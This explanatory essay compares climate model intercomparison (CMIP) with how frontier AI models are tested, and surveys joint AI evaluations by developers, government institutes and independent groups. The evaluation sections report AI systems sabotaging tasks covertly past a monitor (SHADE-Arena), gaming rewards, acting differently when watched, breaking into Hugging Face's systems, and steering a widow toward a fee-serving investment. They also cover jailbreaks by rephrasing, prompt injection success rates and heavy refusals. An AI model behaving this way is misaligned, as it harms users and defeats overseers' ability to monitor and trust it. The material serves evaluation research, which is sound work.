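# Climate Model Intercomparison as a Precedent for Shared Evaluation of Competing AI Models

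## How climate models are compared and how frontier AI is tested

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), climate modelling centres around the world run the same experiments on their own models and publish the results in one format in an open archive. The project began in the mid-1990s and is now in its seventh phase. Scientists outside the centres do most of the analysis, and their papers inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments.

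Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of the day, have no standing programme on the scale of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Each company tests its own models, mostly with tests it chooses itself, and outside groups test whatever they can access. Whether CMIP could serve as a precedent depends on how it works in practice and on how closely testing an AI model resembles testing a climate model.

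### What a coupled climate model is

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. According to McSweeney and Hausfather's *Q&A: How do climate models work?* (2018), a typical global model contains enough code to fill 18,000 printed pages and took hundreds of scientists many years to build.

The IPCC's *Evaluation of Climate Models*, a chapter of its 2013 assessment report, describes how scientists build a climate model. They start from physical laws, chiefly the conservation of energy, mass and momentum, and write them as equations. They divide the globe into a grid of boxes and program a computer to solve the equations for every box, one short time step after another. Then they add approximate formulas, called parameterizations, for processes too small or too complicated for the grid, such as those in clouds. A box is about 100 km across,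 as Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) explain in *Frequently Asked Questions*, but cloud moisture turns into rain on much smaller scales, so every team needs a parameterization for it, and different teams choose different ones. After assembling the parts, the team tunes the model by adjusting uncertain parameters until the simulated climate is stable.

Smaller boxes would remove the need for some of the shortcuts, but they need much more computation. Halving the width of a box in all three dimensions gives 2³ = 8 times as many boxes, and the time steps must also be about half as long, so the computation increases roughly 16-fold. *Types of models*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, gives this calculation and adds that models with 5 km boxes can normally run for a year or two at most, so they can't be used for projections of the coming century.

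In a coupled model, the simulated atmosphere and ocean affect each other as the program runs. A simpler kind of model doesn't simulate the ocean. Instead, scientists give it a record of sea surface temperatures, and the simulated atmosphere responds to them. This works for decades in which ships and satellites measured those temperatures, but not for the future, because ocean warming is part of what the scientists want to find out. The newest type, the Earth system model, also simulates the carbon cycle, including the carbon dioxide that plants and seawater take up.

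A modelling centre is the institution that builds and runs such a model, usually a publicly funded laboratory or a national weather service, such as the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton or the UK Met Office. Its staff write and tune the code and run it on a supercomputer. To take part in CMIP, they also run the model with standard input data on forcings, which are outside influences such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. They then convert the output into the required format and publish it. The sixth phase, CMIP6, had 49 contributing centres, according to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a preprint history by many of the people who run the project.

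### Why nobody can check a projection directly

Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days, and over the years they build up statistics on how often their forecasts are right. The IPCC (2007) contrasted this with climate projections, which reach many decades ahead into conditions with no precise past analogue. Nobody can compare a projection for 2100 with the actual climate until long after people have made the decisions based on it.

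Scientists can test a model on the past. They simulate a period that was well measured and calculate how closely the simulated pattern of temperature or rainfall matches the real one, often as a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. The IPCC's *Are Climate Models Getting Better, and How Would We Know?*, an explainer in the same 2013 chapter, reports steady if modest improvement between generations of models. It also warns that some models do better than others on certain variables, that none is clearly best overall, and that any overall ranking depends on how the scores are combined.

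A model's success in simulating the past is also limited evidence that its projections are accurate. The IPCC chapter found no direct way, in general, to turn measures of past performance into confident statements about how faithful a projection will be. One example is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that a model gives when carbon dioxide doubles. Climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1°C to 4.7°C across the models in CMIP's fifth phase, and a model's error in simulating today's average surface temperature did not correlate with its sensitivity.

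According to Skeptical Science's *How reliable are climate models?*, a 2019 study led by Zeke Hausfather examined 17 projections of global surface temperature published between 1970 and 2007 and found 14 of them indistinguishable from the temperatures observed. This supports the models, but it covers only one global average over a few decades, so it is weak evidence about how well they project rainfall in a given region a century from now.

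This is why researchers are interested in comparing models with each other. Where observations are missing, the spread between models gives at least a rough measure of the uncertainty. Allan and colleagues write that the average of many models often matches observations better than any one model does, because errors in the details tend to cancel.

### From AMIP to CMIP6

Before the late 1980s, modelling groups mostly analysed their own output or shared it with close collaborators. In 1989 the US Department of Energy set up a programme for comparing climate models at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and planning began for the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP). As Durack and colleagues describe it, every group simulated the same ten years, 1979 to 1988, with the same sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and with recommended values for the Sun's output and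 carbon dioxide (345 parts per million). The Livermore programme provided computer time, and many groups got their first chance to run a model for longer than a year. The project included 27 model configurations, and 26 subprojects formed to study the results.

AMIP had no simulated ocean, so it could not address future climate. Scientists designed the first phase of CMIP after a workshop at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in October 1994, and the project dates from 1995. CMIP1 collected simulations of a steady, present-day climate. CMIP2 added a run in which carbon dioxide grows by 1% a year, compounding, so that it doubles after about 70 years (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2). Real carbon dioxide levels have never followed this path, but because every model receives the same increase, differences in the warming must come from the models.

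Researchers who wanted data from these early phases had to register a project. With CMIP3, which began operating in 2004, the organisers opened the archive over the internet to anyone, student or professor. CMIP3 was also the first phase to include a simulation of the whole twentieth century, which analysts could set beside the historical record. The later growth, on the figures of Durack and colleagues, looks like this:

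| Phase | Operations began | Experiments | Data volume | IPCC assessment that drew on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | 12 | 39 TB | Fourth |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | 37 | 1.5 PB | Fifth |
| CMIP6 | 2018 | 322 | over 16 PB | Sixth |

A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes (TB), so the data grew about 400-fold while the number of experiments grew 27-fold. The volumes for CMIP5 and CMIP6 leave out duplicate copies at different data centres. There was no official CMIP4, partly because the organisers wanted CMIP5 to line up with the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. No modelling centre had to run all 322 experiments in CMIP6. A small set of baseline runs, the DECK, was compulsory, and centres chose which of the others to run.

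Scientists disagree about how much the growth shown in the table has contributed to science. In the public review of the preprint *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, the climate scientist Bjorn Stevens wrote that most of what CMIP had to teach was already clear by CMIP3, and that the preprint treats quantity as quality. Another reviewer, Ben Santer, who has studied the causes of observed warming for three decades, credited CMIP with letting researchers check whether the human influence on climate appears across many models instead of one. Yet he too asked for more on the scientific lessons and less on how the project operates.

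### Five elements of CMIP, and the place of the IPCC

Five elements of the programme do most of the work, and an arrangement for AI could have or lack each of them separately.

1. Common experiments. Centres run the same simulations, and CMIP recommends the same input data for all of them.
2. One output format. Since CMIP3 every variable has had a fixed short name, such as "pr" for precipitation, so one analysis script can read the output of many models.
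3. An open archive. The data sit in the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of linked data centres, and anyone can download them.
4. Analysis by outsiders. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, stress that researchers can explore an idea in the public data without designing an experiment or running a simulation themselves.
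5. Continuity between phases. Centres repeat some of the same experiments in each phase. The AMIP experiment is still among them, so scientists can compare a model of today with its ancestors.

In a guest post for the news site Carbon Brief, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five petabytes of data to CMIP7 on the same general plan.

Scientists and policymakers often use the names CMIP and IPCC as if they meant the same thing, which Durack and colleagues set out to correct. The two are separate organisations, and the IPCC does not run CMIP. Modelling centres run the experiments, researchers study the archive and publish papers, and IPCC authors then assess the papers. The IPCC still depends heavily on CMIP. *Contributions to Climate Science of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Carlson and Eyring, 2016) points out that the Fifth Assessment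 Report openly acknowledges its reliance on CMIP5. The two schedules also affect each other. CMIP7 has an "assessment fast track", a small group of experiments that centres should finish early so that the next IPCC reports can use them. As of May 2026, according to Dingley and colleagues, governments had still not agreed when those reports would appear.

### How developers and outsiders test a frontier AI model

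A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, not a simulation like a climate model. Its developer trains it on text, computer code, images and other data until it can write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. Testers give it tasks and examine its output.

The basic tool for testing AI models is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A programming benchmark might consist of 100 software projects, each with a known fault and a hidden set of checks. The AI model tries to repair each fault, the tester runs the checks, and the score is the share of projects that pass. Like opinion poll results, these scores have sampling error. If the true success rate p is 60%, the standard error over 100 tasks is √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 5 percentage points, so a lead of three or four points over a rival could easily be luck. Many qualities that people care about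 can't be tested with hidden checks. When the task is to give sound advice to someone in distress, a person or another AI model has to grade the answer, and graders differ in their judgments.

The harness is the software around the AI model during a test. The tester uses it to set the wording of the instructions, the tools the AI model may use, how much of its earlier work it can still see, and the limits on time and tokens (the fragments of words that these systems read and write). These settings can change a score a lot. An AI model that can run its own code, see the error and try again will usually fix more bugs than the same model given one attempt without running the code. A score therefore reflects both the AI model and the harness, so two companies that quote results on the same benchmark may have run different tests. The same problem would arise in climate modelling if one centre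 raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year and another by 2%, and both gave the experiment the same name.

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a document with benchmark scores, safety test results and the precautions the company has taken. The safety tests check, for example, whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives the people it works for. The company largely decides which tests to include, which settings to use and how much detail to give, and the cards of different companies often differ in ways that make them hard to compare.

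Developers do much of the testing themselves. They have the AI model months before anyone else, can switch off its safety filters, and keep the full record of every run. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and non-profit organisations such as METR, sometimes get access before release by agreement with the company. University researchers mostly wait for the release and then send questions to the public version, whose filters may block the answers they want to study. Some developers publish an AI model's trained parameters, or "weights", which lets anyone with enough computing power test it freely. Whoever runs it, a test measures only the abilities the testers managed to draw out, so a low score may mean that the AI model lacks the ability or that the harness was poor.

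### Where the two fields differ

Public institutions build most of the climate models in CMIP, while companies build most frontier AI. A modelling centre has no customers to lose if a rival finds a flaw in its simulated rainfall, but a frontier developer sells access to its AI model, and its test results matter to buyers and investors. Some of the developer's records, such as a transcript in which the AI model plans a break-in, could also cause harm if misused, which is rarely true of a temperature field.

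Another difference is that all climate models describe one planet, and decades of measurements show where each of them goes wrong. An AI model does not represent any one thing that could be measured this way. People use the same system to draft letters, write software and ask about their symptoms, and they find new uses after its release. A benchmark covers a sample of uses that somebody thought of in advance, and there is no equivalent of the temperature record to show whether the sample was a good one.

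AI testing has some advantages over climate modelling. Developers can see how an AI model behaves with real users within weeks of its release, whereas climate scientists would have to wait decades for comparable evidence. Testers can also put a new question to an AI model in seconds, while a new climate experiment may need months on a supercomputer. But AI testers, like climate scientists, have to use results from the conditions they have tested to predict what will happen in other conditions. The IPCC chapter's caution about predicting the future from past performance applies just as well to an AI model that passes every test before release and is then used in settings no tester anticipated.

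## Three views on how frontier AI developers should be compared

People who want better comparisons of frontier AI models disagree about who should run the tests, and some doubt that a shared set of tests would be very informative. One view is that developers should run the same tests on their own AI models and publish the outputs in one format, as climate modelling centres do. Another is that independent evaluators should do the testing, with access the public doesn't have. A third is that each AI model needs its own safety argument, with evidence about that model in the setting where people will use it. Many people hold more than one of these views, and OpenAI has published arguments for all three.

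### A common protocol run by developers

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a CMIP of frontier AI, so anyone arguing for one has to draw on what people say about CMIP and about joint testing of AI.

In *Climate Model Bake-Off*, the computer scientist Steve Easterbrook (2014) explained CMIP with a comparison to commercial software. He asked readers to imagine that Microsoft had 24 competitors, each with its own version of Word, and that every few years they all ran their programs through the same demanding tests and put the results on the web. Customers could pick the version that suited them, and anyone worried about reliability could study each program's weaknesses. Climate modellers, he wrote, already do this. He did not mention AI, and his comparison depends on readers knowing that the makers of word processors do not do this, but the companies he imagined are commercial rivals,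 as frontier developers are.

CMIP grew without any treaty obliging modelling centres to join, and centres that join have to share their output but not their code. An AI developer could similarly run agreed tests and publish its AI model's answers and the harness settings, while keeping the weights and training methods private. Several companies could start with a handful of tests before any legislature had acted. They would not have to negotiate access, because each would be testing its own AI model.

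Developers have their own reason to want common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which hurt it competitively. OpenAI says it did so without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It argues that with common standards, companies could keep building more capable models without putting the more cautious among them at a disadvantage.

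OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well an AI model predicts a text, as a shared measure alongside other evaluations. If P is the probability that the model assigns to a whole passage and N is the number of tokens in it, the perplexity is (1/P)^(1/N). A model that assigns each correct token a probability of one quarter scores 4, and a perfect predictor scores 1. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that they are hard to compare between laboratories.

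Two AI models can get different perplexity scores just because their developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose both models give the same passage a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, but one developer's software splits it into 200 tokens and the other's into 250. The first model's perplexity is 2² = 4 and the second's is 2¹·⁶, or about 3. The second looks better, although both predicted the passage equally well. The developers could remove the difference by agreeing on the text and measuring per character. CMIP settles questions like this for climate output, and supporters of a common protocol would want the same for AI.

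### Outside testing

Some people think a frontier developer's financial stake in its results is reason enough not to let it evaluate itself. Critics quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compare letting AI companies write their own rules to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis, or letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance.

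The best-known call for outside evaluators came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve AI models so that safety work can keep up. Because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it, his first step is for each company to give outside "embedded evaluators" "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

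His precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports the company's reasoning that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so examiners have to work inside it to spot trouble in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, but it wants to narrow the same gap between what a company knows about its AI models and what its overseers know.

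Supporters add that much of the important evidence can't go into an open archive. Some of it would help people with bad intentions, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators a great deal in private and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. For this to work, the company says, evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the AI model is pretending to share its developer's aims. They also need financial and operational independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

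Outsiders may also think of things that the company's own staff miss. They bring specialist knowledge and can come up with new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator who follows an AI model through its development could find out whether a worrying incident was a single failure or part of a wider problem, which is hard to tell from the finished product.

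Embedded evaluators are different from a common exam, though. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed something closer to an exam. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he wanted qualified third parties to run mandatory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could block an AI model that failed, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. His outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists testing and auditing as one principle and embedded evaluators as another.

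An examiner can compare companies by giving them all the same test, but an embedded evaluator mostly checks whether one company does what it claims, and secrecy makes comparison harder. Clubic reports that the METR team now working inside Anthropic is walled off even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Anthropic also withholds the design of its AI models, partly because the evaluators may work for its competitors too. The terms that give evaluators access to a company may therefore also prevent them from comparing it with its rivals.

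### Case-by-case assessment

A test score describes how an AI model performed in a particular test harness. A hospital that wants the model to read patient records, or a firm that plans to give it server passwords, needs to know how the model will behave in its own systems.

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A short argument might then be enough for a low-risk use, while a riskier one would need much more evidence.

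A company that wants its staff to use a new AI model for programming might argue in its safety case that the AI model rarely attempts anything forbidden and that a monitor catches most of the attempts. To use invented figures, if the AI model attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses 5% of attempts, then in a million tasks there would be about 100 attempts, and the monitor would miss about 5. Reviewers can then ask two questions that a league table position would not help them answer: whether 5 is tolerable given what the AI model has access to, and whether the attempts used to test the monitor resemble real ones.

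OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover alignment (training the AI model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should keep attacking their own isolated test environments to find gaps in containment, and a live monitoring system should alert staff and pause a run before harm occurs. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability.

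The September text applies only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an AI model learns from rewards, and leaves out deployment. OpenAI extended the approach in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before an AI model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before public release. Each review assesses whether the protections are sufficient for the AI model's capabilities and access. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and later more on the AI model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. The same AI model could therefore be acceptable at one stage and unacceptable at the next.

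Some of the reasons to doubt common tests come from researchers who do not argue for safety cases. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that testing a whole system adds sources of variance beyond those in testing an AI model, and that testing several agents working together adds more. A fixed test also stops distinguishing between new AI models once they all pass it.

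The weakness of safety cases is that the company writes the argument and picks the evidence. Two safety cases for rival AI models may therefore have so little in common that nobody can tell which model is safer.

### Where the views are compatible

Amodei wants common standards as well as evaluators. He writes that AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and he expects this to go better if embedded evaluators can verify what each company does.

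Climate scientists have proposed combining common tests with an outside organiser in their own field. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) addresses climate models that learn from data and may not have the laws of physics written into their code. Such a model might reproduce past observations without having learned the underlying physics. The paper recommends regular intercomparison with conventional climate models, run by a trusted independent party. It is the closest published proposal to a CMIP for machine learning, though it covers only climate models.

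Outside testing can also strengthen a safety case. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and described their work as "complementing our safety cases", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether AI models could secretly work against their developer. It has divided the question into four claims:

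- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- it has not occurred during use inside the company;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could go directly into a safety case, with Apollo's findings as evidence for or against it. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

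Common standards can also support case-by-case arguments. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI says that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Two companies could write different safety cases but use the same method to measure how often an AI model escapes from its isolated environment.

The three views could in principle be combined. Developers would run a short set of common tests, evaluators would confirm that the developers had used the agreed harness and published every run, and each safety case would draw on the results. There are probably too few qualified people to do all this at once, so much of the disagreement is about what to do first and which results to trust.

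### Questions on which the views part

1. Will developers take part? CMIP's history suggests that volunteers may be enough. Amodei worries that commercial incentives will push companies into a race to the bottom, and he wants governments to require what Anthropic has volunteered.

2. Who sets the tests? Developers know their AI models best but could leave out the tests that embarrass them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Outside testing does not fully escape the problem, because the companies choose who reviews them, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out.

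3. Are outputs enough? Climate scientists learn a great deal from output alone. People who favour outside testing reply that evaluators must also see how a company trained the AI model and how its safeguards work. According to a person who spoke to Reuters, information that companies regard as vital intellectual property can also be relevant to the risks.

4. Can a protocol keep pace? Researchers can track progress only if some tests stay the same for years. AI developers release new models within months, and a test may be useless before a committee has finished agreeing on it.

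5. Can tests resist gaming? A developer can train toward a test it knows is coming. The AI model may also recognise the test. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, warns that AI models may behave well when they know they are being tested and quite differently in use, as Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports.

6. Do the AI models differ enough for comparison to inform? The spread between climate models gives a rough measure of uncertainty. If rival developers use similar data and methods, their AI models may share the same blind spots, and agreement between them would be poor grounds for confidence.

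7. Who pays? "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while the non-profits in its pilot talks would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should be an embedded evaluator at a company with which they have other significant business. Philanthropy is another possible source. The funder SFF is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping laboratories inspect each other, as thezvi, in *AI #189*, notes.

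## Joint evaluations of frontier AI models so far

Developers, governments and independent groups have compared AI models from different companies. These comparisons differ in who chose the tests, who ran them, whether competing models were tested under the same conditions, and whether outsiders can read the models' answers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other company's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company compared the results with those of its own models. Both ran their tests through the API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

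*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's largest test, in which a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user in conversations with the tested models, starting from 250 short prompts. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another Claude model graded the transcripts, nearly always without information about which model had produced them. On most measures o3 did as well as Anthropic's best public models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. In one simulated case GPT-4.1 recommended putting 55% of a worried 68-year-old widow's money into shares, partly through leveraged funds, because this would earn her adviser higher fees.

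In a second Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times without a list of scenarios to try, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. Anthropic ran both tests on the same six models, but o3's rank differed between them.

The test conditions also favoured Claude. Anthropic had built its harness for its own models, and in most tests the OpenAI models had to write their tool commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts.

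Another test, SHADE-Arena, asks an AI model to finish an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one that a monitoring model should notice. The Claude models succeeded at the sabotage far more often than OpenAI's. To see why, the researchers divided each model's success rate on the harmful task by its success rate on the ordinary one. Suppose one model completes 60% of the ordinary tasks and 12% of the harmful ones, while another completes 30% and 6%. Both have a ratio of 0.2, so the first is more competent in that harness but no better at hiding. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to this difference in competence. They also note that their harness discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most.

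OpenAI (2025) describes a problem with one of its tests. People had searched for conversations that got particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed the same messages word for word to Claude. Claude did slightly better than o3, but the messages may have missed Claude's weak points. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. A user who can look things up might prefer the refusals, but someone who needs a quick guess might not.

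OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and Anthropic also prioritized broad impressions over precise numbers. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* notes that the reports are not directly comparable because each company used its own procedures. The companies released long excerpts but not a full set of transcripts. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which neither company had tested.

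OpenAI and Anthropic nearly held a second round of joint testing. The Information first reported this in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that the companies had reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal "for unknown reasons". He suggests some reasons, such as the risk that a rival would use the answers to train its own model, but these are guesses.

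### Government institutes test together

Government AI institutes run joint exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK coordinates the network, which took its present name around the time of a meeting in San Diego.

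The network has held three rounds of testing, and the latest published results appear to be those of the third, from July 2025. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge and a few other skills. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the leaders of this round. The institutes translated thousands of prompts into ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and compared AI models' grades for the answers with human grades.

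The third round tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The tasks came from public benchmarks, and the models included open and closed ones.

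The institutes chose and ran the tests, mostly to study their own testing. The UK AI Security Institute says the exercises aim to refine best practice for testing. Whereas CMIP studies differences between models, the network's exercises have several testers examine a few models to study differences between testers. If two institutes put the same questions to the same AI model and get scores of 62% and 71%, the difference must come from chance or from their methods, perhaps the wording of the instructions or the rule for marking a partly correct answer. The organizers of an AI counterpart to CMIP would need to understand such differences before interpreting a nine-point gap between two companies' models.

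The exercises are therefore useful groundwork for comparing companies, but they don't make that comparison. The Japan AI Safety Institute announced the publication of evaluation reports for the second and third rounds, but the institutes did not put the underlying answers in an open archive.

### The same cyber ranges for rival models

The UK AI Security Institute has also tested competing models by itself on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range imitates a company's network, and a successful attack on it takes 32 steps. Another imitates an industrial control system, and a successful attack takes seven.

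The institute chose the tests, ran them and gave models from rival developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the same token budget. With 10 million tokens, a 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the attack on the company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved the results by up to 59%. Later models have completed the whole attack in some attempts.

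This is one of the closest efforts so far to a CMIP experiment, because every model gets the same simulated network and the same budget. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, since nobody defends the simulated networks. The institute publishes averages and descriptions but not the networks or the full transcripts.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for its tests of computer hardware, launched the AILuminate safety test in December 2024. Its working groups wrote 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate speech. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test. It sends the hidden prompts to each AI model, and other AI models check the replies for violations.

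The grade depends on how often a model gives an unacceptable reply compared with a reference system that MLCommons built from smaller open models. If the reference fails on 2% of the prompts, a model needs a failure rate below 1% to earn "Very Good" and between 1% and 3% to earn "Good". "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of fewer than one failure in 1,000, which no model met at the launch. Two Claude models and small models from Google and Microsoft got "Very Good", while GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got "Good".

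MLCommons's official test gives competing models the same prompts, which developers can't see in advance. But its grades are broad enough that models failing on 1.1% and 2.9% of the prompts would both get "Good". Outsiders can't investigate the difference, because MLCommons doesn't publish the models' replies.

AILuminate's original test also sends one prompt at a time. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued, in a research paper of 13 November 2026, that such tests may miss how an AI model behaves as a conversation develops. A model can refuse a request at first and comply after the user rephrases it five times.

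### Independent groups that test everyone's models

METR, the non-profit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, also measures AI models from many companies on tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits the curve log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the horizon. β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if the horizon were four hours and each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1, a model would complete about 73% of two-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. METR chooses the tasks and runs them with its own agent software, which it sometimes adjusts for particular models. It has published the outcomes of individual runs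 and its analysis code, but it keeps most of the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its own harness to run a range of benchmarks on models from many developers. It publishes logs of many of these runs, so anyone can read the models' answers. Its best-known test, a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, is an exception. OpenAI paid for the original problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, though Epoch held back a set. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, the conditions are unequal because its rivals can't check that.

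ARC Prize, another non-profit, tests models on puzzles that are easy for people and have been hard for machines. It chooses and runs the tests, bases the scores it certifies on unpublished puzzles, and reports what each model cost to run. It has also released the models' answers to a separate, public set of puzzles.

The newer Frontier Hazard Tracker covers more kinds of risk. It is run by Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the security of AI systems, and compares frontier models on 17 indicators. One is reward hacking, in which an AI model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* summarises results that TechCrunch reported in late 2026. The testers used 25 scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, did best, with a reward hacking rate of 0.8%. Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, had a rate of 50.9%, and Gemini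 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, reached 62.8%. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that size, though the order of the models near the top could easily change with more runs.

Google did best on another indicator, resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two indicators cover different Google models, so the results don't contradict each other, but combining them into one grade for the company wouldn't make sense. Gray Swan chooses the tests, pays for the public assessments and keeps editorial control over the conclusions. It has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

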